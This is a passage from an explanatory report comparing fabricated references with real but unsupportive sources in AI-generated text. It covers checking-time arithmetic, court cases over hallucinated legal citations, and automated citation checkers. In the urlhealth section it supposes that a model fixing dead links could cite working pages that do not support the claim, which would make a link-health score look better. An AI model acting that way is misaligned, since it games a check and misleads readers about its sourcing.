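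This is a strong argument, but nobody seems to have timed the same people checking both whether references exist and whether they support the claims. Timed support checks took from under a minute for a short popular article to more than four minutes for a summary of a news story. Checking existence takes little effort for most references and a lot for a few, such as the 5 to 10 per paper that Bienz and colleagues' software left for a person to trace by hand.

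Some authors check only that a work exists, or don't check at all. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 13 of 75 people who used AI tools (17%) admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them. Fang and colleagues cite an older estimate that 80% of authors don't read the full text of the papers they cite. An author who looks up every title in a bibliography without opening the papers will catch the fabricated references but miss the unsupportive sources, except where a title is obviously wrong for the claim.

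### An hour with 40 citations

A calculation with assumed inputs shows how much the difference in checking time could matter. A document has 40 citations, of which 1 is fabricated and 6 are unsupportive, and a checker has an hour. An existence check takes 1 minute and catches 95% of fabricated references. A support check takes 10 minutes and catches 80% of unsupportive sources. The checker does all the existence checks first, then picks citations for support checks at random from the 39 real ones, and never raises a false alarm.

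The 40 existence checks take 40 minutes and catch 0.95 fabricated references on average. The remaining 20 minutes are enough for 2 support checks. Each has a 6 in 39 chance of examining an unsupportive source and an 80% chance of catching it if it does, so together they catch 2 × 6/39 × 0.8, or about 0.25 unsupportive sources on average.

Now suppose software displays the relevant passage next to each claim, cutting a support check to 1 minute. The same 20 minutes then allow 20 checks, which catch about 2.5 of the 6.

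| Conditions | Support checks | Fabricated references caught (of 1) | Unsupportive sources caught (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, checker searches the source | 2 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| One hour, passage shown | 20 | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| No time limit, checker searches the source | 39 | 0.95 | 4.8 |

The checks in the last row take 7 hours and 10 minutes. That row separates the effect of the time limit from the effect of less reliable verdicts. With unlimited time, the checker catches 95% of fabricated references and 80% of unsupportive sources, a gap of 15 points. With one hour, it still catches 95% of fabricated references but only 4% of unsupportive sources, a gap of 91 points. The time limit therefore accounts for 76 of the 91 points in this example.

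Some of the inputs are close to measured values. Six unsupportive sources in 40 is 15%, about the rate Jeong measured with the main LLM judge. One fabricated reference in 40 is 2.5%, which is more than Jeong's 0.7% but slightly below the lowest rate of probably invented addresses in Rao and colleagues' audit. The 80% for a support check is close to estimates based on the CSIRO experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which used short popular articles. The 1 minute and 95% for an existence check and the 10 minutes for a support check are not based on measurements.

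Under these assumptions, it makes sense to check whether references exist before checking whether they support the claims. An existence check catches 0.024 errors per minute (0.95 divided by 40), while a 10-minute support check catches 0.012. The rates are equal when a support check takes a little over 5 minutes, and shorter support checks are the better use of time. At 1 minute each, they catch 0.12 errors per minute, five times as many as existence checks. A person who skips support checks because they take too long is therefore not necessarily careless, and a tool that finds the relevant passage could make it sensible to check support first.

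The calculation overstates the benefit of checking passages because it ignores false alarms. People in the CSIRO experiment who saw only passages rejected an estimated 16% of correct statements. About 17 of the 20 citations that the checker gets through would be sound, and at that rate the checker would wrongly reject about 2.7 of them. That is roughly half of the five or so citations the checker would reject in total. Rechecking all five against the full sources, at 10 minutes each, would take most of another hour.

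It may also be too harsh because a checker needn't choose citations at random. One reviewer told Fang and colleagues that only three to five of a paper's hundred citations might be truly important to it. Checking those first limits the damage from an error but doesn't make finding one more likely. To find more errors, the checker needs some sign of where they are, and Jeong offers a weak one. The second LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, rated 20.3% of citations to clinical trial registrations unsupportive, compared with 13.0% of citations to PubMed articles.

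How good the rest of an answer looks doesn't seem to help a reader spot an unsupportive source. Jeong compared the citation verdicts with separate grades for whether an answer backed its claims with real evidence. Across 879 answers, Jeong found no detectable association between an unsupportive citation and a failing grade (risk ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31). Of the answers that passed despite an unsupportive citation, 73% also had a citation that did support its claim. A reader who opens one good source in such an answer could easily conclude that the others are good too.

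### How clear the verdict is

A checker can settle whether a reference is fabricated by opening the cited journal issue and finding a different article on the cited pages. Few checks of whether a source supports a claim are so decisive. Doctors judging the same medical source disagreed in more than one case in ten, and the result also depends heavily on how a grader treats partial support. Jeong took 25 citations that had been judged "partial" and had them judged again under a strict rule, with only yes and no as options. Ten became "no". Jeong estimates that treating partial support this way would raise the share of unsupportive citations from 10.6% to about 25%, with the same judge, sources and claims.

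Whether a reference exists can also be unclear, because researchers define fabrication differently. The three reviewers who validated the Lancet audit agreed with a kappa of 0.71 on whether entries were fabricated, while Rashkin and colleagues' trained raters reached 0.69 to 0.79 on support. These similar figures aren't directly comparable, because software had already marked the Lancet entries as suspicious, which removed the easy cases, and Rashkin and colleagues' raters worked on text that any layperson can follow. Most references in an ordinary bibliography are easy to confirm, so support verdicts are probably less clear than existence verdicts, but no one has tested this on the same set of citations.

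A reviewer who suspects, but isn't sure, that a source says something narrower than the claim may also leave it alone, and the problem would then go unrecorded. One reviewer told Fang and colleagues that they avoided strong criticism of work in areas where they weren't confident. Doubts about fabricated references can go unreported too. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 44.4% of respondents said they would either ignore a suspicious reference or check it privately.

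### The case that fabricated references are hard to catch too

*SemanticCite* (2025), which presents a system for checking citations against the full text of sources, describes fabricated citations as "extraordinarily difficult to detect manually at scale". Reviewers at NeurIPS missed 100 of them. A quick check can catch a fabricated reference, but most reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey said that they don't thoroughly check references. The calculation above describes what a diligent person could catch in an hour, whereas many readers and reviewers spend no time on either check and so catch neither error.

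People notice some fabricated references. Of the 75 AI users in that survey, 31 (41%) reported encountering them "often" or "very often". There's no matching figure for unsupportive sources, and one would be hard to interpret because people can't report errors they don't notice.

How easy a fabricated reference is to spot depends on which system wrote it. *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025) found that Microsoft Copilot's invented references were so repetitive that a reader could recognise them at a glance. ChatGPT and Gemini tended to combine real authors or titles with invented details, and some systems mixed false references in with real ones. A reader who only skims the list will catch Copilot's fabrications and miss the others. As systems get better at copying the details of real papers, fewer fabrications will look odd, so skimming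 will become a worse substitute for searching for each paper.

It is also hard to prove that a reference doesn't exist, and *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of current checking tools, lists incomplete databases among the limits of recent audits. The 1-minute existence check doesn't allow for this difficulty, which makes existence checks take longer and leaves less of a fixed hour for support checks. Suppose 5 of the 39 real references don't come up at once, in line with the low end of Bienz and colleagues' figure, and each takes 4 more minutes to trace. The extra 20 minutes use up the rest of the hour, so the checker does no support checks and catches none of the 6 unsupportive sources.

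No experiment appears to have given the same people both kinds of error and counted how many of each they caught. Such an experiment would settle much of the question. The CSIRO participants judged statements against real articles and never saw a fabricated reference. Ding and colleagues used irrelevant pages but no invented ones. The audits of conference papers looked only for references that don't exist. Each study covers only one kind of error, so comparing their results means comparing different people, tasks and definitions.

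### Which error does more harm

An error isn't more dangerous just because it's harder to catch, though hard-to-catch errors are often the more dangerous ones. Jeong argues that in medicine an unsupportive source is plausibly worse than a fabricated reference, because a working identifier lends the claim false authority. In mathematics, Jeong regards a fabricated reference as academic sloppiness. Jeong offers this difference in severity as a hypothesis and says the audit didn't study patients, the truth of the claims or readers' trust.

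The hypothesis depends on readers who click, find a working page and become more confident than if they had found an error. Studies of clicking suggest that such readers are a small minority. The closest evidence on their confidence is Ding and colleagues' finding that random citations, once checked, earned no more trust than no citations. This weakens the hypothesis slightly for obviously irrelevant sources. But most of the unsupportive sources in the PwC study were on the right topic, and no one has tested whether opening such a source makes a reader more confident.

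The harm is also limited in Jeong's own example, since a reader who believed the vaccine claim because of the ophthalmology paper would have a roughly true belief for a bad reason. A fabricated reference can also accompany a true claim, and no study has compared how often each kind of citation accompanies a false one. An unsupportive source is at least real, and may contain the correct figure. But a fabricated reference does more to expose its author once someone finds it, because it is an unambiguous mistake, while an unsupportive source can pass for a matter of interpretation. One of Fang and colleagues' interviewees initially trusted citations but said that finding a mistake would change their view of the papers.

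Total harm depends on both the number of errors that survive checking and the harm each one does. In the one-hour example, the checker misses an average of 0.05 fabricated references and 5.75 unsupportive sources. A missed fabrication would have to do 115 times as much harm as a missed unsupportive source for the totals to match. If nobody checks anything, the ratio is only 6. The ratio therefore depends on how much people check, and nobody has measured the harm done by a single error of either kind.

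## Which of the two errors do courts catch?

Litigation is the closest thing to the missing experiment on who catches which error. A lawyer's brief relies on citations to earlier decisions, the other side pays a lawyer to find fault with them, and a judge rules on the dispute, usually in a public document. The errors appeared in real filings, and the people checking them have a motive that a chatbot's reader lacks. But the record is incomplete because a bad citation appears in it only if someone notices the error and a judge writes about it.

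### A list of caught errors

The best-known collection is *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database run by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It includes decisions in which the judge discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds, or implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opposing party's accusation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions, which he describes as judgment calls. He also offers a citation checker he built, so he benefits from publicity about the problem, but anyone can look up the decisions he lists.

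By 10 October 2026 the database held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company that read the page and its downloadable file two days later. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. The worldwide total had been 1,455 in mid-May. The pace may be slowing, since Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. But Charlotin adds decisions as they come to light, so the latest quarters are probably the least complete.

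Totals also vary by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 US cases, while the two main subscription databases of American law, Lexis and Westlaw, had put warning notices on 889 and 797 decisions respectively, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A British tracker described in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

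Charlotin sorts errors into "fabricated", "false quotes", "misrepresented" and "outdated advice". A fabricated case is a fabricated reference, and a misrepresented case is an unsupportive source. A false quote attributes invented words to a real decision. The "fabricated" category also includes invented statutes and exhibits.

Vaquill AI doesn't break its totals down by type of error, but a 30 May 2026 copy of Charlotin's page shows the categories for the 50 newest decisions, all from 19 to 29 May.

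| Errors listed for the decision | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Fabrication only | 12 |
| Fabrication and misrepresentation, with or without a false quote | 26 |
| Fabrication and false quote | 4 |
| False quote only | 4 |
| False quote and misrepresentation | 1 |
| Misrepresentation only | 1 |
| None listed | 2 |

Of the 50 cases, 42 (84%) involve a fabrication, and 37 of those include at least one invented case. Misrepresentation appears in 28 and false quotes in 14. Other counts show a similar lead for fabrication. Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, found it in 91% of 342 US cases up to October 2025, also using Charlotin's data. Droit-inc reports in *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) that 230 of the 284 decisions (81%) in Courtready, a separate Canadian database, involved nonexistent cases as of 4 November 2026.

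In the table, misrepresentation appears without a fabrication in only 2 of 28 decisions. One likely reason is that a fake case makes the judge or opponent suspicious, so they read the real cases more carefully. Another is that a brief whose only fault is a misread case may never be recognized as an AI case and added to the database. For 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, the database lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so in many of them the judge must have inferred AI use from the filing itself. A nonexistent case is strong evidence of a chatbot, but a misread one isn't, because lawyers were misreading cases long before chatbots.

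### Mata v. Avianca

The first case to get wide attention was a personal injury suit against the airline Avianca. Roberto Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents for opposing a motion to dismiss, and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, Mata's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Castel (2023) found on 22 June that Mata's lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

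Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists 10 fabricated cases, 1 false quote and 7 misrepresented cases, but his summary of the decision names only 6 fabricated cases and doesn't describe any misrepresentation of a real one. The other 4 may be cases cited inside the fake opinions, since the summary mentions "further bogus citations" there. The Southern District of New York's *Mata v. Avianca* opinion begins by describing nonexistent opinions "with fake quotes and citations", and it isn't obvious which category a fake quote from a fake case belongs in. The item counts are therefore rough guesses by whoever coded the entry. Whether a category appears at all is probably more reliable, so the table above counts decisions, not items.

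*Mata* also briefly made Westlaw and Lexis less reliable for checking whether a case exists. Castel attached one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his own opinion as an appendix. Both databases added its full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. According to UNC Law Library, the companies replaced the text with an image within a few days. Until then, a lawyer who searched either database for *Varghese* could have found what looked like a real opinion.

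### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

Steven Feldman represented one of many defendants in a trademark suit by the toy company Flycatcher. On 20 June 2025, despite two years of publicity about *Mata*, he filed a motion to dismiss that contained bad citations. Two days later Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of them. Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that at least thirteen of the cited cases did not exist, and that eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them. MacMull's client also wanted the suit dismissed, but MacMull reported the errors to the court when Feldman failed to withdraw the brief.

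In the final count, 14 of the 60 cases did not exist. A search for the case, or for the quoted words within it, could confirm every error on MacMull's list, so he didn't have to persuade anyone that Feldman had misunderstood the law.

Feldman told the court that he hadn't had time to visit a law library, where he could have used Westlaw or Lexis. He said he had instead run some of his arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, put the brief through an AI citation checker called Paxton AI, and then run it through AI once more. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself, and suggested that these reviews had introduced the errors. Judge Katherine Polk Failla found his account incoherent and accepted only that AI had invented the citations. The case is poor evidence about how well such checkers work, because it's unclear what Feldman did with them.

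He made two more mistakes while defending himself. In his written response, he attributed to *Mata* a sentence that isn't in it. The judge searched Google and found the sentence in a law firm's article about the case. Then, in a proposed reply brief about a New York consumer law, he cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.* with two volume and page references. One led to a criminal appeal and the other to a dispute over rules for pet stores.

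To show that *Himmelstein* existed, Feldman sent the court a screenshot of a search result for a case with a similar name. That case is real, but it concerns credit reporting and never mentions the New York law. If he had cited it correctly from the start, his error would have been an unsupportive source instead of a fabricated reference, and the citation would have passed MacMull's existence check. Failla also caught the mismatch, but by then she was examining everything Feldman filed.

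She entered default judgment against his client on 5 February 2026, according to *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The client lost because of the lawyer's conduct, which included giving evasive answers and repeating the errors after warnings.

### What judges choose to count

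Some judges have explained which errors they leave out. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York federal case excerpted in Reason's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein fined a lawyer $2,500 for fabricated citations. She had also cited real cases on the right topic whose holdings she had "completely mischaracterized". He called those citations grossly misleading and perhaps deserving of sanctions, but counted only the citations that were plainly made up. A tally based on his count would therefore omit the misrepresentation he describes.

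The New York Appellate Division showed the same habit, less deliberately, when it counted fabricated cases but not misrepresentations of real ones. The court credited the plaintiff with identifying six nonexistent cases in the defendant's opening brief. It went on to find at least 23 fabricated cases across five filings, as well as "many other" misrepresentations of fact or law from real cases, according to the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Defence counsel estimated at oral argument that 90% of his citations were accurate, which the court found unacceptable even if true.

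In one federal case, a judge and the opposing lawyers checked the same brief. The judge, in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, found eight places in a company's motion to dismiss where its lawyers cited authorities that didn't support the point or came from the wrong jurisdiction, or quoted authorities inaccurately. The court then waited for the other side's response, which flagged only one of the eight errors, a quotation that did not appear in the cited opinion. A text search can detect that kind of error. The opposing lawyers may have spotted others and thought them not worth the space.

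The law makes fake opinions easier to sanction than misread ones. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. An ambitious reading of a real opinion might meet that test, but a fake opinion can't. A judge in Failla's court who imposes sanctions on their own initiative must also find subjective bad faith, a high standard meant to leave room for zealous advocacy. The New York appeals court treated citing fabricated authority as frivolous by definition, and it is hard to imagine a court treating every overstated holding that way.

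Lawyers defend themselves accordingly. In *Tercero v. Sacramento Logistics* (2025), the plaintiff's lawyer conceded that eight citations had quotation marks around summaries, an error anyone could check, but insisted that the summaries were accurate.

Some real cases plainly don't support the claims they are cited for. One litigant without a lawyer cited *Eugene Di Lorenzo, Inc. v. A.C. Dutton Lumber Co.* to argue that courts excuse self-represented people who misunderstand local procedure. New York State courts published a decision noting that the case involves only companies. Judges sometimes punish errors about real cases even when no cases were fabricated. Charlotin lists a New York lawyer who received a public censure in November 2025 for misrepresenting three cases, and records no fabrication. In May 2026 a federal court in Alabama barred a lawyer from practising before it for six months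 over four false quotations.

Courts can also count fabricated and misrepresented citations together. In March 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each for more than two dozen citations that were fake or misrepresented (LawNext, *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations*, 2026). The judges did not expressly find that the lawyers had used AI.

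### Checking every answer instead

The Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?*, published in May 2024 with a journal version in 2025, avoids the selection problem because the researchers themselves graded answers from legal research tools, without waiting for an opponent to complain. They preregistered the study, fixing their plan before collecting results. They tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, all of which search a collection of legal documents before answering.

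The researchers distinguish answers that invent a case from misgrounded answers, which cite a source that doesn't support them. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. That range includes wrong answers as well as misgrounded ones, and it counts answers rather than citations, so it isn't directly comparable to the shares from the courts. The abortion-law answer that linked to the wrong *Planned Parenthood* decision is typical of what can go wrong when a tool draws on a library of real cases. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. A company could keep that promise in the narrow sense that every link opens a real case, but its customers could still cite the wrong one.

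These products have changed a lot since 2024, and most of the newer evidence comes from court orders. Vaquill AI found 117 US entries involving lawyers in which the tool was named, and in roughly 30 to 40 of them it was a product sold to lawyers. In one, *United States v. Farris*, the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, which belongs to Westlaw's owner. These cases show that such tools sometimes cause the errors, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many sound briefs the same tools helped to write.

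### What the missing cases could change

Fabrications might be the most common error in the database because AI systems produce a lot of them. *Who Checks the Citations?* gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. In the GPT-3.5 era, about 25% were fabricated or mismatched. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024 but was back up to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At GPT-5.1's rate, a brief with 30 citations would contain about two bad ones. If the errors were independent, it would have an 87% chance of containing at least one, which is enough to expose the whole brief. The researchers didn't count real cases cited for the wrong point, so the study doesn't show whether those are more common.

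Fabrications may also be easier to prove, or judges may punish them more readily. The database can't separate these possibilities from a difference in how often each error occurs. Suppose that 84 filings contained a fabrication and half of them reached the list, while 280 contained a misrepresentation and a tenth of them did. The list would show 42 filings with fabrications and 28 with misrepresentations, as the May sample does. It would show the same numbers if those were the only filings with either error and judges had caught them all. Misrepresentation would be more than three times as common as fabrication in the first case and two thirds as common in the second.

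The caught cases are also unusual in the size of the firms involved. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society found that 90% of the law firms in an October 2025 copy of the data were solo practices or small firms. Larger firms may make fewer errors, or they may have staff who find them before anyone files the brief. Staff caught some of the errors in a case covered by AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), where a law clerk found fabricated quotes in a first draft. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven more quotes that were either false or misrepresented.

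Many misreadings that somebody does catch will never reach Charlotin either. A lawyer who thinks the other side has overstated a precedent normally says so in a reply brief, and the judge may agree that the case is distinguishable and move on. This is ordinary advocacy, so no one records an error or asks whether a chatbot wrote the sentence.

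## Can software do the checking?

A program can check whether a reference exists by looking it up in a database or requesting its web address, without interpreting the claim or the source. Checking whether the source supports the claim depends on what both texts mean, so current systems usually leave that decision to an LLM judge.

### Matching references against databases

A matching program searches bibliographic databases for the cited title and scores how closely the best record fits the reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) used this method to check references from ten models. Its program searches Crossref (the main registry of DOIs for scholarly works), OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and gives up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors' surnames and 20 for the year. A reference that scores at least 80 counts as confirmed, 65 to 79 as probable, and anything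 lower as hallucinated.

The title score is based on the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both titles. If a model changes one word of a nine-word title, the titles share 8 of 10 distinct words, which earns 48 points. The total is 88 if the authors and year are right. A reference with the exact title and year but invented authors gets 80. Both count as confirmed, so the rule can pass a title that belongs to no paper, or authors who had no part in the work. A stricter rule would reject more real references with typos.

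Naser had another language model search the web for 225 of the references. The model found all 75 confirmed references, 71 of 75 probable ones, and 8 of 75 that the program had called hallucinated. This check, also automated, suggests that the program was wrong about roughly one in nine of the references it called hallucinated.

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, without looking it up in a database. Given one fabricated and one real reference from a model that wasn't in its training data, it would rank the fabricated one as more suspicious about 83% of the time. That is good enough to decide which references to look up first, but not whether a particular one exists.

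Matching can also repair corrupted references. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three search-augmented models the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for full bibliographic entries. Only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. The researchers then fetched the official records with a program called clibib and had the models revise their entries, which raised the share to 78.3%. The revision introduced new errors only 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.8% when the models searched and revised in a single step. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers also used clibib to build much of their answer key.

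### Why so many flags are false

Naser's program rejected about 42% of the references it checked, all of them generated by language models. Fabricated references usually make up a much smaller share of a published bibliography, so even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) gives an extreme example from İlter's own work. The first version of the study reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be resolved, and treated this as evidence of widespread fabrication. For the re-audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files instead of from PDFs, never counted a failed lookup as proof that a work didn't exist, and settled doubtful cases by hand. None of the 939 citations that the first version called phantoms was fabricated.

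One cause was a pattern for recognising DOIs that also picked up the text after them, so valid DOIs failed. The software had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. The re-audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked (0.14%), so hundreds of the original alarms were false. The original software had missed 9 of the 13 because it had extracted no citations from the papers they were in.

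Nine of the 13 references combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and two of the nine gave the real work's correct arXiv number. An automated comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine. A program that checks only the identifier or accepts a roughly similar title could pass such references.

Ready-made tools have trouble with false alarms too. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* reports a test of five such tools on 104 references from three documents. People had verified 71 and found problems in the other 33, including wrong authors, bad DOIs and works that couldn't be traced.

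| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalRef flagged sound references about as often as bad ones, so its flags didn't help tell them apart in this test, although it expects papers in one particular conference format. The researchers attribute the tools' errors to mistakes in reading references from PDFs, limited database coverage and sensitivity to formatting. The test used only three documents, so the ranking could easily change.

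Almost a third of the references in that test had problems. Given its error rates, RefChecker would raise about 20 false alarms on a list of 40 references with a single fabrication, and it would nearly always catch the fabrication.

### Test cases that are too clean

*CiteAudit* compares checkers on two sets of references. For the generated set, the researchers took 3,586 references from official records and made 2,500 fakes by altering titles, authors and other details. The real-world set has 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones found in manuscripts and other scholarly sources.

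Their own system splits the work among several agents. One extracts the details of the reference, another looks for it among those already verified, and others search the web and scholarly sites. A judge model then compares the reference with what they found.

| Checker | Fakes caught, generated set | Real references flagged, generated set | Fakes caught, real-world set | Real references flagged, real-world set |
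|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| *CiteAudit* system | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in the generated set but 1,379 genuine references in the real-world set. This is probably because references in actual manuscripts, unlike official records, have abbreviations, missing fields and outdated details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, which this doesn't explain.

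The researchers argue that the generated set simulates real errors well, because GPTZero caught almost exactly the same share of fakes in it as in the real-world set. But GPTZero wrongly flagged nearly three times as large a share of genuine references in the real-world set as in the generated one. A developer who tested only on generated cases would have picked GPT-5.2 over Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though Sonnet 4.5 did much better on real manuscripts.

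The researchers also looked into why strong commercial models did badly. The models didn't reliably search when told to, and the source of their evidence was often impossible to trace. This is a reason to prefer software that always runs the search and saves the result.

The *CiteAudit* system did much better than the alternatives, though its developers ran the test. About 14% of the real-world references in the test were fake, as were 75% of those the system flagged. If only 1% of references were fake, the same error rates would make about 16% of its flags correct. The system would still be useful, because a list of 40 references would produce about two false alarms, which a person can trace in a few minutes.

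### Requesting the page

Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line Python program, to check web addresses. It asks the server for the page's status and gives the address one of four labels:

- Live, if the server returns the code for success (200).
- Dead, if the server returns "not found" (404) and the Wayback Machine has a copy. This is a stale link.
- Likely hallucinated, if the server returns "not found" and the Wayback Machine has no copy.
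- Unknown, for any other response or a failed connection.

Because the program is so simple, it misses some bad addresses. If a site returns the success code along with an error message, the page will pass as live. An address on an invented domain will produce a failed connection, so the program will label it "unknown" rather than "likely hallucinated."

The researchers then let three models use urlhealth while answering 435 expert-written questions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could check addresses as they searched and wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer first and checked it in a separate turn, because Google's interface didn't allow both tools at once.

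| Model | Broken links before | Broken links after | Dead or likely hallucinated, detailed breakdown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The "after" rates don't match the study's breakdown of link labels. For GPT-5.1, 0.6% is the share of links labelled dead, and another 1.8% were labelled likely hallucinated. The breakdown may include addresses that the models proposed and later dropped, but Rao and colleagues don't reconcile the figures.

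Unknown links matter more. When the researchers earlier checked such links in a browser, 8.5% to 13.5% were dead, depending on the model. At those rates, the unknown links in this experiment would add another 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points to the share of dead links. Adding these to the breakdown's figures gives roughly 2% for Gemini and Claude and 5% for GPT-5.1. The improvement is real, but the "under 1%" figure is too optimistic.

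GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, benefited much less. It called urlhealth but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers weren't live.

### What a live link can hide

When urlhealth finds a dead address, a model can look for the page's correct address, drop the citation, or cite a different page that works. Citing a different page can replace a fabricated reference with an unsupportive source, which would count as a success in a score based on live links.

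Suppose an answer has 100 citations, of which 16 are dead links and 13 lead to real pages that don't support the claim. The model replaces the 16 dead links with live ones, and half of the new pages support their claims. The share of live links rises from 84% to 100%, and the number of unsupportive sources rises from 13 to 21. The answer is better sourced overall, with 79 citations supporting their claims instead of 71. But eight claims that had an obviously broken link now have a working link to a page that doesn't support them.

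Rao and colleagues didn't test for this. They scored the final answers on whether the links worked, didn't compare the pages with the claims, and don't report how often a model swapped one page for another. They describe Claude's repeated rounds as mostly checking rather than replacing, so swaps may have been rare for that model. Checking whether the cited pages support the claims, both before and after correction, would settle the question.

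Rao and colleagues point out that measures of support also overestimate reliability if they assume every cited page exists. If 13% of the addresses an answer cites are invented and 90% of the remaining pages support their claims, only about 78% of the citations lead to a real page that supports the claim.

### How a support check works, and where it fails

A typical support checker, such as the one Onweller and colleagues built, splits a report into sentences, fetches each cited page, and has an LLM judge compare the sentence with the page. Other systems also search for the most relevant passages so that the judge doesn't have to read the whole source, and each of these steps can fail.

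Splitting a report into sentences can remove context. In the published procedure, the judge receives the sentence and the page but not the rest of the report. A sentence such as "It fell by 12% the following year" then doesn't show what fell or in which year. A pass-or-fail judge also has to reject a whole sentence if its date is right but its percentage is wrong.

Software often fails to fetch the sources that researchers care about most. In Rao and colleagues' larger set, between 6.6% and 17.0% of the addresses blocked automatic requests, and most of these belonged to academic publishers such as ScienceDirect. Of the blocked links they reopened in a real browser, 84% still showed a paywall or a block. A researcher with a university subscription could probably read many of those papers. Rao and colleagues describe BibAgent, a 2026 system for finding miscitations, which was almost perfectly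 accurate on open sources but only 66 to 80% accurate when the cited paper was behind a paywall.

Software can also miss the relevant passage in a source, because search software usually ranks passages by how closely their topic matches the claim. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out that a claim that a treatment reduces a symptom will match papers that mention both, whether they confirm the effect or refute it. They are describing how agents find papers to cite, but the same ranking can mislead a checker. If the search returns the sentence from the 1980 letter saying that addiction is rare, but not the one limiting this to hospital patients, even a perfect judge will approve the citation. Cutting long pages to a fixed length, as Onweller and colleagues did for their relevance judge, creates the same risk.

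At the last step, the judge needs a rule for partial support. Onweller and colleagues' judge had to fail anything uncertain. SemanticCite sorts citations into supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain, and Rao and colleagues report that it reaches 84% accuracy on a weighted measure. Four labels are more informative than two, but they also require the judge to make more distinctions that it can get wrong.

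### How accurate are the judges?

AttributionBench, published in 2024, tested whether models could tell if a source supports a statement. Onweller and colleagues report that even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only 80% on macro-F1. This measure is the plain average of two scores, one for supported statements and one for unsupported ones. Each score combines the share of those statements the model finds with how often it is right when it applies that label. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

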